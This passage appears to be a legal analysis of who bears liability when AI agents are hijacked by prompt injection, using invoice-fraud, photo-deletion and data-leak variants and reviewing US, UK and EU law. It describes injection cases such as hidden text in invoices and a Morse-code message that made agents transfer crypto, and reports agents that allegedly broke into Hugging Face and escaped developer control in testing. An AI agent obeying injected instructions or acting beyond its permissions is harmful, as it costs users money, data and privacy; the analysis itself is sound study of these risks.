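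A full prompt is cheap to build but takes users longer to read. Suppose that in one year a vendor's customers expose their agents to a million malicious texts like the one in variant B. At the Gray Swan benchmark's lowest rate, these texts produce 1,000 harmful proposals. If users approve 80% of the proposals when shown a summary prompt and 50% when shown a full one, the full prompt prevents 300 losses of 3,000 each, or 900,000 in total. Suppose also that the vendor spends 200,000 on the change and users take five extra seconds on each of ten million legitimate approvals. At 20 an hour, their time is worth about 278,000, so the full prompt costs 478,000 and is clearly worthwhile. It would not be worthwhile if it lowered the approval rate for harmful proposals by less than about 16 percentage points. Courts rarely do this calculation explicitly, but the two sides would argue about these quantities.

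A user who shows that a better prompt was worth adding must ordinarily also show that it would more likely than not have prevented their own loss. On the same figures, users lose their files 800 times with the summary prompt and 500 times with the full one, so the full prompt prevents only 37.5% of the losses. This user would therefore need evidence about their own behaviour, such as a record of opening the details or rejecting earlier mistakes.

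A claimant who proposes blocking untrusted instructions should not demand a perfect filter, since nobody has one. The proposed alternative only has to be feasible and reduce the risk. Anthropic's browser tests of auto mode are good evidence that filters can help, although a small vendor may not have access to the same technology.

Vendors may also argue that they followed common practice, since Wang and colleagues found no product that let users label untrusted sources. Common practice is relevant evidence, but not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that they could have avoided with working radios. Few tugs had them, but a federal appeals court still held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

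### Why an approval prompt does not excuse an unsafe design

Comment l to section 2 of the Third Restatement limits the vendor's argument that it gave the user a chance to refuse. If a manufacturer can reasonably design a danger out of a product, it must do so instead of relying on a warning that leaves much of the danger in place. Manufacturers can foresee that people will forget warnings, misunderstand them or fail to notice them.

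In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), a mechanic tried to mount a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch wheel, and the tyre exploded. The Texas Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the manufacturer because a safer design was available, even though a label on the tyre warned of this exact danger. The user in variant A gets less warning than the mechanic did, because the summary prompt doesn't mention the bank account.

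In *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing* (1972), a punch press without a guard crushed a young worker's hand, and the manufacturer blamed his carelessness. The New Jersey Supreme Court rejected this defence because a guard is meant to protect people from that kind of lapse. Permission limits on an agent similarly protect users who approve actions too quickly. The comparison is persuasive in principle, but many courts would now reduce the award for the user's fault instead of ignoring it, and a user who has lost a payment attracts less sympathy than a worker with a crushed hand.

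An approval prompt does more than a warning label because it lets the user stop the action. A court should therefore give the vendor credit for as much risk as the evidence shows the prompt removes. If users refuse half of all harmful proposals, the prompt is a real safeguard. If the vendor's records show that people approve nearly everything within a second, the prompt helps the vendor's legal position more than it protects users.

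Chambers expects service labels, licence terms and disclaimers to protect vendors less in practice once claimants' lawyers persuade jurors that the company could have designed the system differently. That prediction comes from practitioners writing about very large verdicts, so it is less reliable for a dispute over 8,000.

### Failure to warn and ordinary negligence

A product can also be defective because it lacks a reasonable warning. Vendors have already published general warnings about prompt injection, so the argument would be about where and when the user saw them. A help page from six months ago is much less useful than an on-screen notice that the payee has changed since last month.

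The user also has to show that a better warning would have made a difference. As Conway explained in *Garcia*, a failure-to-warn claim fails under Florida law if the claimant didn't read the existing warning or already knew of the risk. The mother did not have to allege a history of heeding warnings, but a user who admits to approving everything unread would have a weak claim. The user's best response is that the vendor made the warning too inconspicuous to notice.

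The duty to warn can continue after the sale. Under section 10 of the Third Restatement, a seller must warn customers later if a reasonable seller would, which depends on how serious the risk is and whether the seller can reach the people affected. An agent's vendor can message every user the same day, whereas a car manufacturer may struggle to trace second-hand owners. The vendor would therefore have little excuse for staying silent once it discovered many invoices with the same hidden text.

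In a Florida suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI denies that it had a duty to warn. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned. A vendor sued over a prompt injection attack would find that argument harder to make, because developers have measured how often such attacks succeed.

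Negligence does not require a product, so a claimant can use it even if a court classifies the agent as a service. It also covers what the company did after launch, such as how it monitored the agent and responded to complaints. Conway held in *Garcia* that the defendants could owe a duty of care because releasing the app had allegedly created a foreseeable risk they could control. A tool vendor fits that description well because it chooses the agent's permissions and can change the approval prompt.

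Claimants may not need to explain exactly what went wrong inside the model. In the Axios article on liability, the law professor Anat Lior argues that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from the circumstances alone. The inference is weaker for prompt injection, because even a carefully built agent will occasionally obey hidden text. The vendor's choice to give the agent unrestricted access to payments is much better evidence of carelessness than the failure alone.

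Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties. Under negligence, a vendor that takes every reasonable precaution owes nothing for the attacks that still succeed. Victims bear those losses unless whoever wrote the malicious content can pay, or a court or legislature imposes strict liability.

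### Why lost money is harder to recover

A claimant can prove a bad design and still lose because of the *economic loss rule*, under which American courts generally do not award tort damages for purely financial loss. The rule exists because people with a contract can bargain over financial risks in advance, and because one careless act can cause financial losses that spread through an economy almost without limit.

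The rule is particularly strict in product liability. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), defective turbines damaged only themselves, but the ships' charterers had to pay for repairs and lost income. The US Supreme Court, applying maritime law, limited the charterers to any claims they had under their contracts. The Third Restatement likewise allows product liability claims only for harm to people or to property other than the product itself, and for financial losses that follow from such harm.

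In variant A, the consumer has lost only money (8,000), so a product liability claim would probably fail, however poor the approval prompt was. In California, an ordinary negligence claim against the vendor would face a similar obstacle. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), a homeowner accused his bank of carelessly handling his requests to change a loan, and the California Supreme Court rejected the negligence claim because his financial loss arose from a contract. The consumer also has a contract with the vendor, which may limit the vendor's liability to $240.

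Florida's highest court, by contrast, confined the economic loss rule to product liability in *Tiara Condominium v. Marsh & McLennan* (2013). A consumer there might do better to deny that the agent is a product and sue for negligence, though they would still have to establish a duty of care.

Two other claims may avoid the rule. Many courts allow recovery for negligent misrepresentation, which could apply if the screen showed false information about the payee. State consumer protection statutes commonly allow claims for financial loss caused by deceptive business practices, and Conway let such a claim proceed in *Garcia*. Under either claim, the parties would again dispute whether "Pay invoice 4471" is misleading and who misled the user.

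Variant B depends on whether deleted photos count as damaged property. In *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), New York's highest court held that people can sue over the wrongful taking of electronic records, as they can over paper ones. But in *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court interpreting an insurance policy held that data and software were not tangible property. Neither case concerned product liability, so the consumer has an arguable claim but no secure precedent.

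The customers in variant C have also suffered financial loss, but they never had a contract with the vendor or the model provider, so the argument that they should have bargained for protection doesn't apply to them. The fear of unlimited liability still applies, because one leak can affect thousands of people. This conflict helps explain why courts disagree about data leak claims.

### When the model provider is liable

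The claimant may also want to sue the model provider, especially if the tool vendor is small. Section 5 of the Third Restatement sets a separate rule for component suppliers. A supplier is liable if the component itself was defective and that defect caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in building the component into the product, doing so made the product defective, and the product's defect caused the harm.

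Google's position in *Garcia* is an example of the second possibility. The mother alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to Character.AI's design and supplied cloud services and specialised chips that the app needed to run. Conway held that these allegations were enough for the component claim to proceed. She would not have allowed it if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public.

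The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thought the reasoning might extend to any company that lets others build its language model into their products, though he disclaimed expertise in product liability. That seems too broad, because Conway relied on a close relationship between two companies. A provider that sells model access to thousands of vendors on standard terms may never see their approval prompts, and under the comments to section 5, technical advice alone is not substantial participation. The provider's position would change if its engineers helped to choose the agent's permissions, or if it supplied a ready-made approval screen that displayed only summaries.

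It is less clear when the model itself is defective. All language models are somewhat vulnerable to prompt injection, so that alone is unlikely to make one defective. A claimant could compare models. In the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded many times more often against most rival companies' models than against the best model. A gap that large suggests safer designs are feasible. The provider could answer that its model is cheaper, or that it is a general-purpose component, like sand or gravel, which isn't defective just because a buyer uses it dangerously. The component argument is weaker if the provider advertises the model for building agents.

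Causation may be easier to prove against a model provider than against the designer of an approval prompt, because claimants can run the same malicious email through two models many times. If the agent's model follows the email's instructions in 30 of 100 runs and a safer model does so in only one, the safer model would have prevented about 97% of the losses. If the counts are five and three runs, it would have prevented 40%, which does not meet the "more likely than not" standard. The test would have to use the original settings, so a provider that has withdrawn the old model should keep a copy.

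The provider may also have a duty to warn the vendor. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), the California Supreme Court accepted that a supplier can meet its duty to warn end users by adequately warning a knowledgeable buyer and reasonably relying on that buyer to pass the warning on. The supplier, which dealt in raw asbestos, lost because it had not met those conditions. A model provider that tells vendors how often injections succeed and advises them to restrict payments should be better protected than one that publishes only its best score.

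If one company is both vendor and provider, the claimant can skip these questions. The company is responsible for the finished product and cannot blame a supplier for the model. Its knowledge is also easier to prove, because its own injection tests show what it knew when it designed the approval prompt. It could have reduced the risk through the model, the permissions or the screen, so the claimant has more alternative designs to propose. If the companies are separate, each can argue that the other should have prevented the loss. Lior thinks leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting and deploying their models should share it when those companies' choices contribute to the harm.

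### California's and Colorado's new statutes

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, is the most relevant American statute. It added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code, which rules out only the defence that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants can still raise any other affirmative defence and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others.

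The vendor in variant A can therefore still argue that the user approved the payment, that the content author caused the loss and that nobody could have foreseen this attack. The consumer must still prove the whole claim. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), acknowledges that the committee knew of no defendant who had won with the forbidden defence. It cites Air Canada's argument about its chatbot in *Moffatt* as an example of an attempt to use that defence.

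Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that under California's AB 316 courts would exclude evidence about causation and other people's fault. According to a later analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), senators amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify its effect on defences and evidence. The Assembly then approved it by 78 votes to none (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025). This history makes it difficult to argue that the statute prevents a vendor from relying on the user's approval.

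Colorado has gone further in dividing fault between companies, but only for discrimination claims. Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026). The statute covers automated technology that materially influences important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a home or a loan. If someone sues over unlawful discrimination, the court divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to their relative responsibility.

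Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* says that under Colorado's new statute, a developer is liable only for uses it intended, documented, marketed or contracted for, and that the statute adds no new joint and several liability. The statute also voids some indemnities, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, says that the statute creates no new right for individuals to sue.

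None of the running case's variants involves discrimination, so the Colorado rule does not apply. The Colorado General Assembly's list of covered fields includes financial services, but paying an invoice is not a decision about whether someone qualifies for a financial service. The statute is still a useful model for a legislature that wants to divide liability for agents. Its test of intended use would probably favour claimants in variant A, because a vendor that sells an agent to pay bills can hardly argue that paying bills is an unintended use.

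### The federal preference for lawsuits, and the cases against OpenAI

In autumn 2026 the Trump administration preferred lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Legal experts interviewed by Bloomberg doubted that existing law was adequate. One of them, law professor Gabriel Weil, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and no one would be liable.

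The administration's approach depends on injured people being able to win their claims. Someone who lost $8,000 under a contract that limits liability to $240 and requires arbitration is unlikely to put much pressure on a vendor, even if the design was plainly careless.

Some members of Congress want to change the law. Stanciuc reports that a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable for failing to place reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care, which amounts to strict liability. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators of both parties wanted both makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability.

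Two suits over the attack on Hugging Face are testing existing law. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint relies on California's computer crime statute, which forbids knowingly entering a computer system without permission, and cites section 1714.46 to prevent OpenAI from blaming the agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Section 1714.46 removes that one defence, but the nonprofit must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly.

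California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit on 16 November. It accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). The state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI objects that the suit appears to single it out.

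The agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on test versions of OpenAI's models, and no user approved their actions, so the cases may be more useful on foreseeability than on approval. The state alleges that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. A claimant in the running case could similarly use a vendor's records of earlier injections to show that the vendor should have expected another.

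### Britain's law was written for physical goods

In Britain, part I of the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but it defines a product as goods or electricity. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes the regime as applying to physical products. In *St Albans v ICL*, one of the appeal judges said that a disk carrying a faulty program counted as goods but that the program alone did not. That case concerned a different statute, but it suggests that a court might not count an agent that a consumer uses through a website as a product.

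Even if the Act covered software, it would compensate only death, personal injury and damage to property that people ordinarily use privately, and the property damage would have to exceed £275. The consumer's lost £8,000 in variant A and the customers' £40,000 in variant C fall outside those categories. The family photos in variant B are private and the loss is large enough, but the consumer would have to persuade a court that a photo file is property under the Act.

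A product is defective under the Act if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect, given its instructions, warnings and likely use. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about an artificial hip, the High Court held that whether a safer design was available could be relevant, though a claimant does not have to prove that one existed. The Act also gives a component's maker a defence if the defect lies entirely in the design of the finished product. A model provider could use that defence if the vendor had created the danger by giving the agent excessive permissions.

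The government has accepted that the statute needs review. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, began its review in July 2025 and is considering whether to include downloadable software. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) calls the statute "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. Parliament's most recent product safety statute, the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025, did not change the strict liability rules (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

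The Commission's consultation paper, summarised on its *Product Liability* page, proposes keeping the existing defences but updating them for digital products. Claims now generally expire ten years after the producer supplied the product. The Commission proposes restarting that period when a producer substantially modifies a product, and extending it to 25 years for harm that takes a long time to appear. These longer time limits would matter little for a payment that goes missing the same day. Extending the 1987 Act to software would matter more, but only for variant B unless Parliament also allowed compensation for purely financial loss. These are proposals for consultation, and the 1987 Act still applies.

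British claimants can also sue in negligence, but English courts are as reluctant as American ones to award damages for purely financial loss. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), a contractor's workers cut a power cable to a steelworks. The owner recovered £768 for the metal damaged in the furnace and the profit lost on it, but not the £1,767 profit it would have made from four more batches while the power was off. The consumer's loss in variant A is purely financial, like the lost profit on those four batches.

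There is an exception, dating from *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), if the defendant took responsibility for the claimant's financial interests and the claimant reasonably relied on that. It might cover a vendor that sells an agent to manage someone's bills. But the consumer has a simpler claim in contract, for breach of the Consumer Rights Act's duty of care and skill, because contract law compensates financial loss. The model provider in the running case has no contract with the consumer and has probably never communicated with them, so a claim against it would be much harder. The customers in variant C face the same difficulty with both companies.

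## What share falls on the author of the malicious content?

An author who hides new bank details in an invoice intends the loss, whereas the user and the companies are at most careless. That makes the author the easiest party to hold liable, though usually the hardest to collect from. In some American states, the author's share of the blame reduces what the careless parties owe.

### What the victims can claim from the author

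In variant A, the consumer can sue the author for fraud (deceit in English law). The author knowingly gave false bank details so that someone would pay the wrong account, and it should not matter that the author didn't know who would. The consumer's careless click does little to help the author's defense. Lewis Brisbois' *Applications of Joint & Several Liability in CA Personal Injury Lawsuits* explains that in California, someone who commits an intentional tort cannot have the award reduced because the victim or a third party was negligent. The House of Lords took the same view of a victim's carelessness in the deceit case *Standard Chartered Bank v Pakistan National Shipping* (2002). However, American courts require a fraud victim's reliance to be justified, so a consumer who ignored a plain warning could still have difficulty.

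Conversion, the wrongful taking or destruction of someone's property, fits variant B if the court follows New York's *Thyroff* decision on electronic records. Trespass to chattels covers lesser interference with belongings, including computers. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent critical emails to thousands of Intel employees. The California Supreme Court rejected Intel's trespass claim because the emails neither damaged its computers nor impaired their operation. Deleting an archive is clearly an impairment, but copying customer records, as in variant C, may leave the computer working as before.

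The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking statute in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, also lets victims sue, but its limits exclude much of the running case. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1030, a claimant normally needs at least $5,000 of "loss" within a year, including the cost of investigating an attack and restoring data. The consumer in variant B spent only $3,000 and, unlike a prosecutor, can't add losses from related attacks on other computers. The consumer in variant A lost $8,000, but stolen money may not count, because the Supreme Court in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) read "loss" as concerned with technological harm, such as corrupted files. Neither consumer can use the statute against a careless vendor, because it rules out claims for negligently designed software.

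### Which crimes the author commits

American prosecutors would probably start with wire fraud, which means using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by false pretences. The offence doesn't depend on anyone's access to a computer, so it clearly covers variant A. It carries up to 20 years in prison. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) predicted that prosecutors would add wire fraud to computer crime charges against people who attack AI systems.

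The CFAA is harder to apply because most of its offences require access to a computer without or beyond authorisation. Under *Van Buren*, as Ropes & Gray explain, people exceed their authorisation by entering areas that are off limits to them, but not by misusing information they were allowed to see. Khanna argues in *Ignore Prior Instructions* that someone who plants malicious content never enters a forbidden area, because they write in their own document and the agent that reads it has its user's permission to go everywhere it goes. The Ninth Circuit's view that Perplexity's users were the ones accessing Amazon lends some support to this argument.

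Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that prompt injection can be unauthorised access. He compares it to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. That is illegal even if the form is open to everyone. But he writes about people who manipulate a chatbot directly to get past its restrictions, whereas the content author in the running case doesn't interact with the agent directly.

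Prosecutors have two ways around this problem. One is to charge a CFAA offence that doesn't require access. It covers anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages data without authorisation. Khanna doubts that ordinary language qualifies, but an instruction to an agent to delete folders is surely information, so variant B fits the offence reasonably well.

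The other route is a general federal rule that punishes people who wilfully cause an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves. It resembles the older doctrine of the innocent agent, which applies when a criminal uses an unsuspecting person to commit the offence. *Operational Agency* also draws on that doctrine. The author in variant C would have committed a crime by breaking into the firm's computers and copying the customer records. Getting an unsuspecting employee's software to send the records instead should not make taking them lawful, though no court appears to have decided the point for prompt injection. California's computer crime statute may be simpler to use because, in a passage McCarthy quotes, the Ninth Circuit described it as concerned with the person "accessing or causing the access".

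British law fits prompt injection better. Section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence for a person to cause a computer to perform any function in order to secure access they know is unauthorised. The intent need not concern any particular computer, so an author can commit the offence without knowing whose agent will read the text. Section 3 closely matches variant B. It covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair data or hinder access to it, or who is reckless about doing so. Causing such an act counts as doing it, and the maximum sentence is ten years.

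The author in variant A commits an offence under section 2 of the *Fraud Act 2006* by sending the invoice, whatever the agent and the user do next. The section covers anyone who dishonestly makes a false representation, intending to make a gain or cause a loss. Submitting the false statement to a machine is enough, "with or without human intervention". The *Fraud Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* give phishing emails as an example. In another example, a person pays with a card they have no authority to use, and it makes no difference whether the merchant is deceived.

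### Why the author rarely pays

Victims first have to find the author. The litigant who hid text in a Connecticut court filing was easy to identify because he had filed it in his own case. Bush and Gray (2026) report in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that the judge noticed unusual white space while reading the documents on paper. A fraudster is more likely to use a false name and a bank account that somebody else opened.

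Many authors will also live abroad. The Computer Misuse Act covers people who target a computer in Britain from another country, but the police still have to catch them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) shows that prosecutors pursue foreign suspects when the sums are large. The three are accused of defrauding companies of $129 million by using AI to impersonate executives and British lawyers, and one faces extradition from London, according to Law360's *US Charges 3 Over $129M AI Scam Using Fake UK Lawyers*. Prosecutors are unlikely to make that effort over one $8,000 invoice. Some attackers are beyond the reach of any civil claim. OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) links North Korean groups to major breaches that year, when thieves had taken more than $600 million in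 cryptocurrency by April.

Victims occasionally get money back. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) describes an attacker who used a Morse code message on X to make two AI agents transfer tokens worth at least $150,000. About 80% of the funds later came back and the rest remained in dispute, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. More often, the money is gone by the time anyone identifies the thief. Liability insurance usually excludes deliberate wrongdoing, and if a criminal court orders the offender to compensate the victim, the victim can collect only what the offender is able to pay.

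### When the author's crime excuses a careless party

A vendor may argue that the crime was a *superseding cause*, an intervening act so independent that the careless party is no longer legally responsible. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), gasoline from a derailed tank car ran into a street, and a man struck a match that ignited it. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway could be liable if the man had only meant to light a cigar, but not if he had lit the gasoline maliciously.

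Modern courts are more likely to ask whether the crime was one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. Section 34 of the Restatement (Third) on physical and emotional harm limits liability to harms that result from those risks, even when someone else's independent act also contributed. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably allows misconduct by the victim or a third party. Both sections concern physical harm, so a court could apply their reasoning to lost money only by analogy.

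English law has a similar exception. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator who was alone in a house left the door unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and a thief stole a bracelet and clothes. The Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because theft was the very thing he should have guarded against. In *Dittman*, Pennsylvania's highest court applied similar reasoning to a data breach. The hackers' crime did not relieve the employer of responsibility, because its poor security had created the opportunity.

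A vendor that lets an agent read strangers' emails and pay unfamiliar accounts is careless mainly because some strangers send malicious content. The author's crime should therefore not excuse the vendor in variant A, or the careless employee and firm in variant C. It might excuse a vendor whose only mistake was failing to warn that the agent sometimes misreads handwritten amounts, because hidden text is unrelated to that risk.

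Vendors have a better argument about duty. In *Graves v. North Eastern Services* (2015), the Utah Supreme Court explained that people must take care in what they do but generally have no duty to stop a third party from harming someone, unless they have a special relationship with the third party or the victim. A care company's employee had sexually assaulted a child who had been playing outside one of the company's homes. The company had attracted children with sweets and a paddling pool, but the court treated the claim as one about failing to prevent a crime because the parents mainly complained that the company had not properly checked or supervised the employee. The court still found a duty because the company had the power to control its employee.

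A vendor has no such control over a content author. In variant C, the vendor could say that it has no relationship with the customers and that they are complaining only that it failed to stop a stranger. The customers can answer that the vendor's own software sent their records. That answer seems right, because the vendor built the permissions and the approval prompt.

### How the author's share changes what the vendor pays

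Suppose a jury in variant A puts 60% of the fault on the author, 25% on the vendor and 15% on the user. Nobody can find the author, and no term in the contract limits the vendor's liability. The amount the vendor owes then depends on how the court treats the author's 60%.

| Treatment of the author's share | Vendor pays | Consumer bears |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability: only the author owes it | 2,000 | 6,000 |
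| Joint and several liability: the vendor must cover it | 6,800 | 1,200 |
| The jury leaves the author out, and the other shares become 62.5% and 37.5% | 5,000 | 3,000 |

Under several liability, a consumer who was 15% at fault bears 75% of the loss. The vendor pays less the worse the author's conduct looks to the jury, so if the jury assigns 90% of the fault to the author and 6% to the vendor, the vendor owes 480. Under joint and several liability, the vendor that pays 6,800 may claim 4,800 back from the author, but that right is worth little if nobody can find the author. Some states divide an uncollectable share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault, which also produces the 5,000 in the last row.

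But leaving the author out can hurt the user. Suppose the author's share is 60%, the vendor's 15% and the user's 25%. Without the author, the user's share rises to 62.5%, and the user recovers nothing in a state with a 51% bar.

### Which American courts count the author's share

States disagree about whether a jury may compare deliberate wrongdoing with carelessness. Utah allows it because three of the five justices in *Graves* held that "fault" in the state's statute includes intentional acts. The jury could therefore assign a share to the employee, although the parents had dropped him from the suit. Utah abolished joint and several liability in 1986, so the company would owe only its own share. Lee acknowledged that the statute left some room for doubt and invited the legislature to reconsider. The two dissenters thought legislators had meant only negligence and similar kinds of fault.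 According to Law.co, a legal website, they also warned that the majority's rule could weaken duties to protect people from deliberate harm.

Texas even lets a defendant ask the jury to assign a share to an unknown criminal, which would help a vendor when the author is anonymous. In either state, the vendor in variant A would probably pay 2,000. Leesfield's *Survey by State of Apportionment of Fault in Inadequate Security Cases* lists Kentucky and Louisiana as also allowing the comparison, but it relies on law from the 1990s.

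In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a gunman had shot a man in a Wal-Mart car park. Florida's highest court refused to let the store reduce its liability by blaming the kind of attacker it should have protected customers against. Under the same approach, the vendor would pay 5,000.

California juries do assign criminals a share of the fault. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a jury put 75% on a man who had attacked a bar's customer, 20% on the bar and 5% on the customer. But the state limits several liability to non-economic harm, such as pain and suffering. The consumer's 8,000 is an economic loss, so the vendor would owe 6,800.

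Section 14 of the Restatement (Third) on apportionment leads to the same 6,800. Under it, someone liable for failing to protect a person from the specific risk of an intentional tort owes the wrongdoer's share as well as their own. Otherwise, they would pay less because of the crime they should have prevented. The vendor could argue that its duty was not specifically about crime, because displaying an account number also guards against innocent errors, such as a misread digit. That argument is unconvincing from a vendor that has published warnings about prompt injection. A statute like Utah's is a larger obstacle, because a court cannot use the Restatement to override it.

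British courts generally keep joint and several liability, so the vendor would owe just as much if the author could not be traced. The EU's new product liability law likewise does not let a manufacturer pay less because a third party contributed to the damage.

### Can the victim sue the site that carried the text?

If the hidden text was on a forum or in a shared document, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act usually prevents the victim from suing the company that hosted it in the United States, because courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court applied this rule even though a man had complained to AOL about false advertisements carrying his phone number. A forum that ignored reports of an injection would probably have the same protection. It would lose that protection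 if it had helped create the unlawful content, as a flat-sharing site did in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) by requiring its users to answer discriminatory questions.

The tool vendor might also raise a section 230 defence, since a stranger wrote the hidden text. That defence should fail, because the consumer is complaining about the vendor's own permissions and approval prompt, and the vendor's agent wrote the words "Pay invoice 4471". No court appears to have ruled on this defence.

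European hosts have narrower protection. Under article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for content it stores for others if it doesn't know that the content is illegal and acts quickly once it finds out. In a claim for damages, it must also have been unaware of facts that made the illegality apparent. The Act imposes no general duty to monitor, so a host will seldom know about white text on a white background until someone reports it.

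A report gives a host knowledge of illegal content only if it is precise enough for a careful host to recognise the illegality without detailed legal analysis. Someone reporting hidden text therefore needs to quote it and say exactly where it is on the page. A host that then does nothing loses the exemption for that content, but the victim must still find a rule of national law that makes the host liable. Even then, the report would mainly help people whose agents read the page after the host received the report.

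## How does the EU's new product liability law divide the loss?

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a company that sells a defective agent will not be able to reduce what it owes by blaming the criminal who exploited the defect. The directive, *on liability for defective products and repealing Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), imposes strict liability for defective products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. No court has yet decided a case under it.

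The Directive is generous to claimants on who must pay and how much, but it covers only certain kinds of loss. Of the losses in the three variants of the running case, only the deleted photos in variant B clearly qualify.

### Who is the manufacturer of an agent?

Article 4 of the EU's new law includes software in its definition of a product, whereas American courts have not yet settled whether an agent is one. Under Recital 13, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles, it makes no difference whether the software runs on the user's device or in the cloud. An agent that a consumer uses through a website therefore counts as a product, even if it is free.

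Information is not a product, and the recital gives e-books and media files as examples. In variant B, a vendor would have a weak argument that a misleading label such as "clean-up" is mere information, because the label is part of how the software works and the software itself deleted the photos.

The manufacturer is whoever develops a product, has someone else develop it, or sells it under their own name. The tool vendor is therefore the agent's manufacturer, even if it licensed the whole agent and added only its own logo. The model is a component, and its provider is the component's manufacturer. This should be true even if the vendor reaches the model over the internet, because a digital service counts as a component if the product cannot perform one of its functions without it. Under Article 8, the vendor is liable for a defective component that it built into the product. The component's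 manufacturer is also liable if the component made the finished product defective.

A user may also connect the agent to another company's tool, such as a photo organiser. Under recital 18, the vendor is responsible for that tool if it presents the tool as part of the agent, but not merely for making the connection possible or recommending a brand. Developers who release free, open-source software outside any commercial activity are exempt, but a vendor that builds such software into a commercial agent is liable for defects in that software.

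Article 8 also lets consumers claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU, which matters because many vendors and model providers are American. If the consumer cannot identify a liable company in the EU, a distributor must name one within a month or become liable itself. Someone who subscribes directly through an American company's website may have no importer or distributor to sue.

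### Which losses count?

Article 6 of the Directive covers only three kinds of loss: death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for professional purposes.

Variant B fits the last item. Article 4 uses the EU's general definition of data, which includes visual recordings, so family photos qualify. (The law firm Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* criticises Lithuania's draft for narrowing the protection by using this definition, but the Directive uses it too.) Recital 20 expressly includes the cost of restoring lost files, so the consumer can claim the 3,000 without proving that a photo is property. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee classifies such losses as pure economic loss but would still compensate them, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*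 (2026).

Some facts could still defeat the claim. A consumer who can restore the photos from a backup at no cost has suffered no material loss. A wedding photographer who also uses the files for work cannot claim for them, because recital 22 excludes data with any professional use. The law excludes physical property only if it is used exclusively for work. Compensation for the photos' sentimental value depends on national law.

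The consumer in variant A has suffered pure economic loss, which under recital 24 does not by itself trigger liability. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about companies that sell agents under their own brand. The payment would also be hard to claim as a data loss, because the agent relied on false bank details in the invoice without corrupting any of the consumer's own data. If the hidden text had made the agent overwrite the supplier's bank details in the consumer's records, that would be corruption of data, and Article 6 covers all material losses that follow from it.

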